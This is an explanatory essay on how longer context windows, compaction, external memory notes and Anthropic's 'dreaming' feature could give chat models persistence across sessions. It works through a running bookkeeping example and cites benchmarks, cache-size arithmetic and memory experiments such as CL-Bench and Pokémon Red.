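# Could a context window and memory system turn a chat model into a persistent agent, and what would that change for capability and risk?

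## What does a chat model lack that a persistent agent has?

A chat model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a large language model trained to answer messages. On its own, it starts every conversation from the same state and keeps nothing when the conversation ends. A persistent agent acts over many conversations and carries its knowledge, unfinished aims and acquired skills from one to the next. Developers already provide some of this continuity by saving notes and feeding them back to the model, and researchers are working on models that keep learning after release. How far these additions can go matters for capability because much human work takes months and depends on what people learn while doing it. It also matters for safety because a system that keeps changing may stop resembling the one its developer tested.

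### Weights, tokens and sessions

A model's weights are the numbers inside it that are adjusted during training. After training, the company normally doesn't change them. Everyone who uses a given version of the model uses the same weights, and no conversation changes them.

A model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are on average a little shorter than an English word. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the process for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Software first turns the text into a sequence of integers, each pointing to an entry in the model's vocabulary. The model then produces new tokens one after another, and the software turns those back into text. At every step the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and that probability depends on two things only:

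*P*(next token | weights, context)

The context is all the text in front of the model, including instructions, the conversation so far, any documents, and whatever the model has already written of its answer. The context window is the maximum length of this text, measured in tokens. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* compares the window to working memory and distinguishes it from the text the model learned from in training. Claude Fable 5.2 and Anthropic's other current models have a window of one million tokens. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* estimates that 128,000 tokens hold a book of about 300 pages, so a million hold nearly eight such books.

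A model can learn new things within its context window. Given a few examples of an unfamiliar notation, it will usually continue in that notation. This is called in-context learning, and it doesn't change the model's weights.

A chat model does not remember a conversation in the ordinary sense, even while the conversation is going on. The program around the model sends the whole conversation again with every new message, and the model reads it afresh. Bolin describes Codex's requests as "fully stateless", meaning that no request relies on the server having stored an earlier one. The total amount of text sent therefore grows with the square of the number of calls. If each of 100 calls adds 1,000 tokens, the last call carries 100,000 tokens and all the calls together carry about five million. Providers avoid most of the repeated computation by reusing their work on the unchanged beginning of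 the text, which lowers the cost but does not change the model.

A session is one continuous run of this kind, and it ends when the program discards the context. Anthropic's *Agents that remember* (2026), the announcement of a workshop for developers, warns that an agent loses everything it learned each time they close a session. ChatGPT and Claude can still recall things about a user from last month because a program summarises old conversations and puts the summary into the context of each new one, without changing the model's weights.

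### The agent loop

In current usage, an agent is a chat model plus a program that calls it repeatedly and gives it tools. Developers call the program a scaffold or a harness. In Bolin's example, a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project. The program assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of its working folder and the user's request. The model outputs a request to run a command that prints the README. The program runs the command, adds the result to the end of the prompt and calls the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool request. If the user then complains that something is missing from the diagram, the next round starts with all the earlier text in the prompt.

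One round can involve hundreds of tool calls, enough to fill the context window. Codex handles this by compacting the older material, replacing it with a shorter version so that work can continue.

The loop lets a model act, and its actions can outlast the session. The edited README is still on the disk the next day, but the reasons for the edit and the two approaches that failed first are lost unless something recorded them. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem* quotes Anthropic's engineers describing this problem in long projects, where "each new session begins with no memory of what came before."

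### Knowledge, aims and skill

"Memory" covers several things a persistent agent would need. Continuity of knowledge means the system remembers what it has found out. Continuity of aims means it resumes unfinished work and keeps its commitments without a reminder from the user. Continuity of skill means it gets better with practice.

Suppose an assistant keeps the accounts of a firm that imports machine parts, from January to June. In January, the finance director mentions that a foundry that supplies the firm dates its invoices by when the goods ship, not when the invoice is issued. In February, the assistant promises the auditor a corrected ledger by the end of March. Every month, it reconciles the firm's books with the bank statements. A human bookkeeper would become noticeably quicker and more accurate at this by June.

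Suppose the firm gives the assistant only a searchable archive of all its past conversations. When someone asks in June about the foundry's invoices, the assistant answers correctly. But the auditor never receives the promised ledger, because the assistant has no aims that would lead it to act on the promise, which stays in the archive with no effect until somebody searches for it.

A task list would let the assistant keep its aims between sessions. Each morning a program starts a session and gives the model the open items, and the ledger goes out on 31 March. But the assistant gains no skill. Its June reconciliation takes as long as January's did and contains the same kinds of mistake.

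Suppose the firm instead skips the archive and the task list, and pays a developer to retrain the model's weights on five months of corrected reconciliations. In June, the assistant works quickly and accurately. But it can't report what it did last Tuesday, and its context doesn't include the fact that an auditor is waiting.

The boundary between knowledge and skill is blurry. A note to "check the exchange-rate date first" is knowledge, but it may well improve the assistant's next reconciliation. The sensible test for skill is performance on new cases, regardless of what produced it or whether the assistant can recite the lesson. An assistant would pass if it made fewer errors in June than in January on statements it had not seen before.

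### The comparison with amnesia

Writers on language models often compare them to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but cannot form new long-term ones. *TransformerFAM* (2024), which proposes a model with a built-in working memory, took the comparison from the film *Memento*, whose hero forgets everything after ten minutes and tattoos important facts on his body. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues develop the comparison more fully in *Nested Learning* (2025). In their account, a model has the distant past, stored in its weights during training, and the immediate present, held in its context. Nothing passes from the context into the weights, so the model forms no new long-term memories. In this comparison, note files and archives correspond to the diaries and notebooks that patients use to manage their days.

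The comparison with amnesia fits in that a chat model has no path from its context to its weights, but it understates how much new information the model can keep available. The best-known patient, Henry Molaison (H.M. in the literature), developed severe amnesia after the surgeon William Scoville operated on both his temporal lobes to relieve his epilepsy. He could hold new information for about 30 seconds, according to *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M*, a review of famous neurological cases. A model with eight books' worth of text in its context has far more information available.

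A chat model is worse off than H.M. in learning skills. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* (Stanley and Krakauer, 2013) describes an experiment in which Brenda Milner had H.M. trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days, although each day he had no memory of having done the task before. *A Case of Post-Traumatic Retrograde and Anterograde Loss of Autobiographical Memory* notes that he also learned the layout of his house by walking around it daily. A chat model has no counterpart to this learning, because its weights are the same after a thousand reconciliations in a thousand sessions as they were before the first.

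Stanley and Krakauer disagree with the many neuroscientists who took H.M. to show that skill and knowledge are independent. H.M. received spoken instructions each time he did the task, and in later studies amnesic patients could not perform such tasks unless the experimenters explained them again each day. With unfamiliar tools, patients' movements improved from day to day, but only if someone told them every day what the tools were and how to use them. Stanley and Krakauer conclude that these patients retained "motor acuity", meaning steadier and smoother movement, and that skill in the everyday sense also requires knowing what to do. This is partly an argument about the word "skill", but however one uses the word, somebody has to tell the retrained bookkeeping assistant every morning whose books these are and what is due.

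A chat model's earlier context can also be restored, unlike a patient's lost memories. If a program saved Tuesday's full transcript, it can send the same tokens to the same weights on Friday, and the model can continue the work from where it stopped.

### Continual learning and what it can change

Researchers call the missing ability continual learning, but they don't all define it the same way. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* (Subramani, Arike et al., 2026) defines a continual learner as an agent that "undergoes persistent updates during deployment", meaning while people are using it. Whether an agent meets this definition is close to a yes-or-no question, but how effectively it learns is a matter of degree. Effectiveness depends on how constantly the agent updates, how efficiently it gains useful knowledge and capabilities from the updates, and how well it retains the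 capabilities it already had.

An update counts as persistent if it lasts long enough to be useful, so a single session that ran through a months-long task would qualify even if the operator deleted everything at the end. Notes that a human writes into an agent's memory can also qualify, though Subramani and colleagues rate them a weaker form because human effort is slow and scarce. By this definition, continual learning already exists in any coding agent that reads a file of project notes at startup, but Subramani and colleagues find that it is not yet effective enough. In AI research, agents together gather experience much faster than any one person, but they still had not matched, from start to finish, what capable people can do after years of practice.

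They list five parts of an agent that can take a lasting update:

| Part | What an update changes | Where this happens now |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that training sets | Mostly in research; Cursor, a maker of programming tools, has updated its Composer model from users' sessions as often as every five hours |
| Context window | The text in front of the model, such as a growing record of past attempts | In products, usually within one session |
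| Memory banks | Notes, files or stored internal states that the program can fetch later | Text notes in products, stored internal states in research |
| The surrounding program | When to plan, when to call the model, what to run between calls | Some research agents edit their own program |
| Tools | What the agent can do outside the conversation | People add most of them; some agents build their own |

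The five things a chat model lacks differ in importance. The next token depends only on the weights and the context, so a memory bank influences what the model writes only when the program fetches something from it into the context. Even a perfect archive is therefore of little use if the program searches it badly.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) defines continual learning more strictly, as growing more competent as the world changes. A system that stored every conversation but never got better at anything would not meet this definition, though Subramani and colleagues would count it as a poor continual learner. The study compared eight updating methods on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and concluded that continual learning is "not a single capability". Different changes in the world call for different responses. With yearly financial filings, the learner should keep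 the patterns that hold from year to year and ignore the rest. When a single fact changes on Wikipedia, it should update only that fact. No method was best at everything, but results from one small model are weak evidence of how the methods would rank on the largest models.

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier knowledge or skill when new training overwrites it. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) wrote twenty invented facts into a small model's weights, one at a time. Afterwards, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts if each round of training had only repeated a statement, and 46% if each round had used varied examples.

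Text can suffer a similar loss. One method in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* rewrites the model's standing instructions without changing its weights. It raised performance on financial questions by almost 40%, but nearly all of the gain disappeared after the method revised the instructions for biology. A later revision can delete earlier instructions even though the frozen weights preserve what the model learned in training.

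Developers can give a chat model continuity in three ways. They can lengthen the context window, so that a session holds more before anything has to be dropped. They can add external memory, which consists of files or databases that outlast the session and can be read into the context of later ones. Products already use both methods. The third method, consolidation into weights, changes the model's weights so that what happened in a session stays available after its text is gone. For models in use, this is still mostly at the research stage.

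## How far can a longer context window take an agent?

The simplest way to stop the bookkeeping assistant forgetting is never to end its session. If the context window held everything from January to June, the model could refer to the foundry's invoicing habit, the promise to the auditor and every past correction without any change to its weights. Models do adapt within a session. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, describes in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) how he writes with a language model passage by passage. He rewrites its bad early suggestions, and after about four paragraphs it starts to make good ones. The model loses that feel for his taste when the session ends. A longer window delays this loss, but every extra token takes more memory and computation, and the added length helps only if the model can still use what it read long ago.

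### What the model stores for each token

Current chat models are mostly transformers, networks built from a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention lets a token draw on the tokens before it. Several attention heads do this side by side. For every token, a head computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The query represents what the current token needs from the earlier text, the key represents what an earlier token has to offer, and the value carries the information itself. The head multiplies the query *q* with the key *k* of each earlier token, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values *v*:

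output = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*v*ᵢ, where *w*ᵢ = exp(*q*·*k*ᵢ / √*d*) / Σⱼ exp(*q*·*k*ⱼ / √*d*)

Here *d* is the length of each list, known as the head dimension. When the assistant dates a foundry invoice in June, the January tokens that state the dating rule should get large attention weights and the small talk around them should get almost none. (These weights are temporary results, not the trained weights of the model.)

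A token's keys and values depend only on the text up to that token, so they don't change as the text grows. The program keeps them in fast memory instead of computing them again. This store is the key-value cache, and its size follows from the design of the model:

bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens

The factor of 2 accounts for storing both a key and a value. Llama 3 8B, a small open model that Meta released in 2024, has 32 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2 bytes per number, so each token takes 131,072 bytes, or about 131 kB. A million tokens, far more than the model accepts, would need 131 GB, eight times as much as its weights.

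The cache also makes it affordable for an agent to send its whole history with every call. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists a price of $8 per million tokens for new input and $0.20 per million for cached text. Making 100 calls with a nearly full million-token context would cost about $800 without the cache and about $30 with it.

### Why long texts cost so much, and how to make them cheaper

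In full attention, the standard design, the model compares each new token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens, so the attention work per token grows in proportion to the length of the text. A text of *n* tokens takes about *n*²/2 comparisons in every head of every layer, and a text twice as long takes about four times as many. The rest of the model does a fixed amount of work per token, so attention grows from a small part of the total computation in a short chat to most of it in a very long one.

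Full attention takes this much computation because it is designed for nearly lossless recall, according to a post on NVIDIA's developer blog. People manage without such recall. Someone who attended a first lecture on machine learning has probably forgotten the lecturer's opening word but kept the intuition. Most ways of reducing the computation give up some of full attention's recall.

The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a combination of two such methods. Compressed attention merges the keys and values of several neighbouring tokens into one entry, using a weighted average that the model learns in training. Sparse attention then uses an indexer, a small component that takes little compute, to score every compressed entry against the current query, and runs the full attention step only on the highest-scoring entries. The most recent tokens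 stay uncompressed, since they usually matter most. Some layers skip the selection and instead compress much more heavily. At a million tokens, the resulting cache is about 2% of the size of the cache in a common design with 8 key-value heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2 bytes per number, as in Llama 3 8B.

DeepSeek went further in September. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), groups of layers share one cache instead of each layer keeping its own, and the program stores most of the numbers in about 4 bits instead of 8. Such reductions multiply, so halving the size of an entry, the number of entries and the number of layers that store them would leave an eighth of the cache. The part of the cache that grows with the text now takes 890 bytes per token. The company's first model needed 437 times as much, and Llama 3 8B, which has roughly a seventieth as many weights, needs about 147 times as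 much. The work for each new token also rises by only a quarter when the context grows from 4,000 tokens to a million. Some layers still scan the whole text, but in the second half of the network one layer picks out a pool of promising positions, for example 16,384, and later layers search only that pool.

The indexer may pick the wrong entries. If it passes over the January remark about the foundry, the model will date the June invoice as if the remark were not in its context. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports no systematic loss of ability in the company's tests, but warns that selection errors "may still cause capability degradation in untested boundary cases". A very long context with sparse attention has some of the weakness of a searchable archive, where a fact is useful only if the search finds it. Other designs replace the growing cache with a fixed-size memory, which has to overwrite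 some of its contents to store new information.

### Three years of work in one context

In 2025, a contributor to an online forum roughly estimated how long a context window would have to be to hold a career's worth of experience, or at least enough to get good at a job. If a person reads or thinks about 40,000 tokens a day, that comes to 1.2 million tokens in a month and 44 million in three years. By this estimate, a million-token window already holds almost a month of experience, and three years would need a window 44 times as long.

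With the cache of Llama 3 8B, three years at 40,000 tokens a day, or 44 million tokens, would take up nearly 6 TB. A rack of 72 linked NVIDIA chips of the generation that data centres began installing in 2025 has about 14 TB of fast memory, enough to hold this. Larger models with full attention need more. In 2024 the programmer Simon Willison quoted the start-up Magic's calculation that a 100-million-token cache for Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model at the time, would fill 638 of NVIDIA's H100 chips for a single user. At that rate, 44 million tokens would need about 280 chips. At 890 bytes per token, they would take up 39 GB, about half the memory of one H100, and the bookkeeping assistant's six months would take up less than 7 GB.

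So memory no longer rules the idea out, at least for models designed like DeepSeek's. Computation is still a problem for full attention, because reading 44 million tokens takes about 1,900 times as much attention computation as reading one million. Cost is also a problem, because an agent can make hundreds of calls in an afternoon, and at Fable 5.2's prices a single call with 44 million tokens already in the cache would cost almost $9.

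The estimate of 40,000 tokens a day is also uncertain. *The huge potential implications of long context inference*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, puts the figure at about 100,000. It assumes that a person reads 30,000 tokens a day and thinks for six working hours at the speed of speech, which adds 60,000. A year is then about 35 million tokens, and three years more than 100 million. Both daily estimates assume that text is a good enough record of the work. If an agent has to watch a screen, at two images a second and 250 tokens per image, it fills a million tokens in about half an hour, and Epoch AI calculates that eight months would take 10 billion. The lower figures seem reasonable for a bookkeeper who works with ledgers and emails, but not for a video editor.

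A larger uncertainty is whether a model could make good use of so much text. The forum estimate included the caveat that this might not work at all without training that rewards using very long contexts. Such training is hard to arrange. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) points out that training texts rarely contain passages that depend on something much earlier. Developers can instead let a model practise on long tasks and reward success, but Epoch AI notes that if each attempt takes weeks, developers must also wait weeks to find out whether a new training method helped.

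### Advertised and usable length

The context windows on sale are far smaller than 44 million tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page lists a million, of which the model can write at most 128,000 in one answer, and Fable 5.2 has the same window. Both of DeepSeek's 2026 models are also limited to a million. Epoch AI, writing when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro already had a million-token window, found that context lengths were growing 30-fold a year. At that rate, leading models would have windows of tens of millions of tokens by now. Cost partly explains the shortfall. Google DeepMind had a version of the older Gemini 1.5 Pro with a 10-million-token window and, according to Epoch AI, held it back because it was too expensive to run.

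How much of a million-token window a model can use depends on what it has to do with the text. In the oldest test, "needle in a haystack", the model has to find a fact in a sentence hidden in a long stretch of unrelated essays. *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026) describes this test as largely saturated, meaning that recent models nearly always pass. They do worse when the relevant facts are many and scattered, or when the question shares no words with the hidden sentence.

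The *DeepSeek-V4* report compares three models on two harder tests, both with a million tokens of context. In MRCR, the context contains many near-identical exchanges, and the model must reproduce a particular one, such as the fourth on a given topic. CorpusQA requires analysis across a large body of documents.

| Model | MRCR (finding the right passage) | CorpusQA (reasoning over many documents) |
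|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.9 | 71.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 83.5 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.3 | 53.8 |

All three scored about 21 points lower on the reasoning test, but the tests are scored differently, and CorpusQA might be harder at any length. DeepSeek's model found passages about equally well at lengths up to 128,000 tokens, then gradually got worse. Its results also depended heavily on how much it could reason before answering. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored only 44.7 on MRCR and 35.6 on CorpusQA.

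GraphWalks gives a cleaner comparison because it sets two tasks on the same kind of text, a list of links between points in a network, and repeats one of them at different lengths. In the easier task, the model names every point that links directly to a given one. In the harder task, it follows the links outward step by step. Agentpedia, a website about AI agents, reports the scores from the safety and capability document that Anthropic published with its Mythos 5 model in June 2026. At a million tokens, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 out of 100 on the easier task. On the harder task, it fell from 91.1 at 256,000 tokens to 79.4 at a million, while Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model, fell from 85.9 to 68.1. Longer contexts therefore lower scores, most of all when the model has to chain many facts together, but the newer model lost less.

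The difficulty of a task can matter as much as the length of the text. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested nine model configurations, including GPT 5.4 and Opus 4.6, on texts of 128,000 to 365,000 tokens. Several did quite well on the easier versions of the tasks, but performance "uniformly crashes" as the questions get harder. These models are a generation or more behind Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so their exact scores are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026. But the pattern shows why a single number for "usable length" is misleading. The same model may find the foundry remark among a million tokens and still fail to work out, from 300,000 tokens of ledgers, which of forty suppliers changed their terms twice.

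Tests on real documents are mostly shorter than the context windows of commercial models. *You don't need long context* (2026) describes two. LOONG has 1,600 questions that typically depend on several complete financial reports, legal cases or academic papers. AA-LCR has 100 human-written questions about sets of documents averaging about 100,000 tokens, a tenth of a million-token window. Most tests also score only the final answer, and *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* objects that a model can get the answer right by guessing or from what it learned in training. The paper's own test requires the model to cite the lines that support its answer.

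A further problem is that an agent wrote much of the text in its own context. Epoch AI mentions Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine business. Models sometimes behaved erratically and lost large sums well before their windows were full. Users had noticed something similar in long chats, where a model's earlier mistakes could influence it so strongly that starting a new chat worked better.

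Even so, agents do benefit from the extra room. When DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash by trial and error on programming tasks, raising the maximum context to a million tokens kept improving its results on the longest ones. The larger window also let the company keep more of the model's reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.2 deleted its reasoning whenever the user sent a new message, so in a long project it had to reconstruct it each time. *DeepSeek-V4* keeps all of it when the model is using tools, but still deletes it in ordinary conversation. An agent can then still have its reasons for an edit it made the day before, as long as both days' work fits in the window.

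### What happens when the window is full

Sooner or later a long project outgrows any window. The program can then cut off the oldest text, which is simple but loses whatever was in it, or it can use compaction and replace the old text with a summary. Waites (2026), in *The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself*, describes a working version, in which a separate program supervises the agent:

1. The supervisor watches how many tokens each call uses and steps in when the count passes a threshold, in this case 150,000.
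2. It pauses the agent, so that no new input arrives.
3. It copies out everything in the agent's context.
4. It sends the copy to a language model with a request to summarise it.
5. It puts the summary in the place of the old text.
6. It lets the agent continue.

In one short trial, a summariser reduced 3,404 tokens to 541. A summary like this is written before anyone knows which details the later work will need. The summary tends to keep results because they are prominent in the conversation, and they are often also recorded in a file or ledger. The reason for a decision is easier to lose because it may appear only once, in a remark made hours earlier.

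Patel ran into this with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. He and the agent would work out an optimisation with some effort, and he would then compact the session. Afterwards, Claude Code often reversed the optimisation because the summary did not include the reason for it. The agent could still see the code but not why it was written that way, so undoing the change could look like a sensible correction.

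That was in June 2025, and the evidence of improvement since then is indirect. Windows have grown, so compaction happens less often. Waites gives 200,000 tokens as the usual window size in March 2026. A job of two million tokens would fill a window of that size about ten times, but a million-token window only twice. Anthropic announced in June 2026 that Fable 5 can keep to a long task over millions of tokens, and that its work improves when it draws on notes it has written. Millions of tokens are more than its window holds, so some form of compaction or note-taking must be working reasonably well. But Anthropic was describing its own product, and it didn't report how often summaries drop the reason for a decision. Waites thought in March that the field in general did not manage agents' memory very well.

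The loss can affect safety as well as quality. Waites gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot about a gambling problem and then talks about sport for four hours. The summaries keep the sport but drop the gambling problem, so when the user asks for betting tips, the chatbot no longer has the information that should have stopped it from giving them. Each further compaction summarises an earlier summary, so more detail is lost each time.

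One remedy is to pin important passages, so that the program copies them word for word into every new context. If the pinned text is at the very start, its keys and values stay valid after compaction, and the model has to process only the new text that follows before it can continue. But the user or the agent must recognise in advance that a passage is worth pinning, and the reason behind an optimisation may not look important until the agent is about to undo it.

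The program can also save the full transcript before compacting it, so that the agent can look up what the summary left out. To do so, the agent needs some sign that text is missing. Waites asked a freshly compacted agent whether it had been through compaction, and it answered no. It could describe the summary in its context accurately, but said it was a briefing the system had supplied at the start of the conversation. When Waites added a line to the context giving the number of compactions so far, the same model answered correctly.

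## How does external memory carry an agent from one session to the next?

Compaction leaves a summary in an agent's context, but a new session starts with nothing from earlier sessions unless a program loads information from external memory into its context. Anything the agent remembers from last month was therefore loaded during the current session.

Anthropic tested how well this works in *The components of agent memory* (6 November 2026), with experiments on database questions, a video game, a company's files and legal documents. PyTorchKR cautions in a Korean summary, *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), that the experiments use different models, data and scoring, so their results can't be combined into a single ranking of memory methods. Anthropic was also testing its own models in its own set-ups.

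### From a remark in January to an invoice in June

Suppose the finance director makes the remark about the foundry's invoice dates on 14 January. The program saves the session transcript, so the remark is on disk whatever the model does. The model can also write files using a tool, but in the middle of January's reconciliation it has to guess whether the remark will matter again. If it correctly guesses that it will, it adds a line to a file about suppliers: "Foundry: invoice date = shipping date (finance director, 14 Jan)."

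When a new session starts in June, the program loads a short index that lists the supplier file. When a foundry invoice arrives, the model requests the file, and the program adds its text to the context. From then on, the model processes the note like any other text in the window, but it still has to recognise that the note applies to this invoice.

In July the foundry changes its software and starts dating invoices by the day it issues them. The note is now false, but nothing in it shows that. The model or a person has to notice the conflict and rewrite the note, preferably keeping the old rule with an end date in case the auditor asks about June. If the firm later stops buying from the foundry, the note should be deleted, because notes that are no longer needed make the others harder to find.

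### Where to keep the record

The remark could be stored in several forms, and most working systems combine them.

| Form | What it holds | How a later session gets it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw logs | Full transcripts of past sessions | Searches or rereads them | Very long, and mostly irrelevant to the task at hand |
| Selected notes | Rules, observations and plans that the model chose to record | Opens the right file | Limited to what seemed important at the time, including mistakes |
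| Linked wiki | Pages on each subject, with links to notes and sources | Follows the links | Takes a lot of work to build and maintain |
| Searchable database | Any of these texts, cut into passages and indexed | Sends a query and gets the closest matches | Misses passages that don't resemble the query |
| Text loaded at the start | A short index, current goals, standing rules | Already has it in the context | Uses tokens in every session and carries any error into all of them |

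A database search can work by keywords or by meaning. To search by meaning, a separate model turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. The program does the same with the query and returns the passages whose lists point in the most similar direction:

similarity(*q*, *p*) = *q*·*p* / (‖*q*‖ ‖*p*‖)

A query about foundry invoice dates would probably retrieve the January remark, but one about "unexplained differences in June" might not, even if the remark explains them.

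Text loaded at the start avoids this problem, because the agent doesn't have to search for it or even know it exists. But the text has to be short. 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a Chinese account of Anthropic's study, mentions a warning in Claude Code's documentation that the model follows instruction files less closely as they get longer. Claude Code therefore loads only the first 200 lines or 25 KB of its main memory file, roughly 6,000 tokens of English. That part serves as an index to the rest.

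### Deciding what deserves a note

When an agent writes a note, it has to predict what will be useful later. HunterJay, who writes on an online forum about AI, explains in *Prosaic Continual Learning* that this is hard because the model must work out what it knows that a fresh copy of itself would not. To do that, it has to separate what it learned in context from what is in its weights. The agent that Waites questioned just after its context had been summarised could not even tell that this had happened.

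Anthropic measured this ability with Continual Learning Bench, or CL-Bench. In one of its tasks, the model answers a series of questions by querying a database. After each attempt, it receives the correct answer and can write a note. Every question starts a new session, and only the memory folder carries over. Ideally, a model that gets a question wrong records the failure, proposes an explanation, tests it and writes down a rule for future questions.

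According to 机器之心, Claude Sonnet 4.6 only got as far as proposing explanations, and left untested guesses in scattered files. Opus 4.7 merged its notes into one reference document and began to mark which facts it had checked. Opus 5 was the first to complete the whole cycle. Most of its entries contained a rule and how it knew the rule was right, along with answers to earlier questions and warnings about traps. PyTorchKR gives the average rewards for the three strongest models:

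| Model | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.564 | about 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.644 | 0.833 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.655 | 0.838 |

If skill means doing better on new cases, these models gained some skill from text alone. But the task makes this easier than most work does, because the model sees the right answer after every question. A bookkeeping assistant might not get feedback on a mistake until an audit months later.

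Anthropic also tried giving the models rules about what to record, one rule at a time. When it told Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 to record only failures, both lost most of the benefit of having a memory. This may be because the rule excludes much of what made Opus 5's notes useful, such as confirmed answers and methods that worked. Telling these models only that they had a memory folder clearly improved their performance.

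Weaker models needed more instruction to use their notes. Sonnet 4.6 read its notes before answering less than half the time, and its score nearly doubled with instructions to read them first and test its explanations. Sonnet 5 read its notes nine times out of ten without a reminder. Anthropic now gives its strongest models only a brief instruction to write a note when someone asks for one or when something is clearly worth keeping.

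The difference between generations is easiest to see in Pokémon Red, a long video game in which the player wins badges by beating the leaders of eight gyms. Anthropic gave each model a memory folder and compared the folders after about 10,000 steps. Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025, had won one badge and filled 225 folders with 413 files, making one for every battle, item and character it met. Fable 5 had four badges and only nine files in two folders, plus a top-level file called global.md.

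Sonnet 3.7's notes kept going out of date because the game state kept changing, and it spent more and more time on them. Around step 10,000, it started its fourth "master" folder. Over the next 17 steps, it created six files, deleted nine and made no moves in the game.

Fable 5 wrote down only what the game would not show it again. The screen shows the player's money and position at every turn, but plans and tested strategies are lost unless the model records them. Its global.md held the current goal, plans for the coming gyms and its own rules for using the memory. One folder held directions for routes, and the other held lessons about how the game works. After failing seven times to catch a Magikarp, one of the easiest creatures to catch, it changed the rhythm of its button presses and succeeded at once. It then noted that it should do this after three or more failures. That rule may be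 a superstition, since it rests on one catch, but the model would treat it as a finding in later sessions.

Fable 5 is a far better model than Sonnet 3.7 in almost every way, so the comparison can't show how many of Fable 5's three extra badges came from better notes. To find out, Anthropic would have to give Fable 5 the 413 files, or give Sonnet 3.7 the nine files. But the 17 steps without a move show that a bad memory can use up effort that should go into the task. Opus 5.5, which also kept a small set of notes and revised them as it played, finished the game.

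### Correcting notes by dreaming

A model writes its notes before the outcome of its work is clear. In a process Anthropic calls dreaming, a model later rereads records of past sessions while the agent isn't busy, and uses them to correct and reorganise the notes. This does not change the model's weights, unlike a Google method that also borrows the idea of sleep.

Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced dreaming, a feature of the company's service for running agents, as a research preview for developers in May 2026. The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn* reports that dreaming reads an existing memory store and, optionally, up to 100 past sessions, then builds a new store with duplicates and outdated entries removed. The original stays intact, so an operator can compare the two and go back to the old one if the new one is worse.

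机器之心 retells an example from the Pokémon experiment in which a false note misled Claude. The player has to cross Mt. Moon, a cave system with its entrance in the west and its exit in the east. Near the entrance is a one-way drop that puts the player back on the road they came from. Claude used a nearby Pokémon Center, a building where players heal their creatures, as a landmark, but wrongly noted that it was on the eastern side. On leaving the building, Claude concluded that it had crossed the mountain and marked Mt. Moon as done. A few steps later it fell down the drop. Its navigation tool did not show the drop, so Claude explained the new evidence in a way that fitted the false note, deciding that it had merely walked too far west.

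Anthropic then ran dreaming on the folder that contained the error. Claude compared the note with the session records, found the mistake and rewrote the note. With the corrected folder, it walked straight back to Mt. Moon, crossed it and reached Cerulean City, the next town. With the uncorrected folder, it fell down the drop three times, wrote that it should stop going in circles, retreated to an earlier town for supplies and never reached Cerulean City. This is a single comparison, and the researchers knew in advance that the folder contained a serious error, so it doesn't show how often dreaming finds the errors that matter.

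*Can an LLM dream?* (Zou, 2026), a student experiment from the University of Waterloo, offers some evidence from outside Anthropic. The experiment put Claude Opus 5.5 through ten simulated days of conversation, each 130,000 tokens long. Every night the model read the day's transcript and edited its memory, which by the end could hold at most 117,000 tokens, or about 9% of everything it had seen. It then answered 76% of the questions about the ten days correctly, compared with 14% when the memory just held as much of the most recent conversation as would fit.

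Rewriting also helped the agent apply what it had learned. For example, one simulated user had only about 15 minutes at a time but never asked for shorter tasks. An agent that had picked this up would split a long job into short parts with clear stopping points. With nightly rewriting, the agent acted on 64% of such facts in tasks similar to the original conversations and on 53% in different ones. Without it, the agent acted on 8% in both kinds of task. These results varied widely between the three conversation histories. The baseline agent also could not search its old transcripts, so the experiment doesn't show that rewriting beats a searchable archive.

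Dreaming depends on accurate records. Zou also replaced details in 40% of the conversation turns with plausible but wrong ones before each rewrite, and recall fell to 60%. The model often stored the wrong detail as fact even when another turn still contained the right one. It was much better at spotting and leaving out passages from *Moby-Dick* inserted into the transcripts. In the Pokémon case, the records were a reliable log of the game. But if the finance director had misremembered how the foundry dates its invoices, the transcript would contain the same mistake as the note.

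An agent also needs to update or remove its notes when the world changes. Bronsdon (2026), in *The State of Agent Memory*, cites a study in which the facts changed partway through. An agent that only added entries to its memory scored 0.21, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31. Outdated entries can therefore leave an agent worse off than having no memory. Bronsdon also cites a survey of 435 papers on always-on agents, which found that researchers focus more on accumulating and retrieving information than on controlling, recovering or discarding it.

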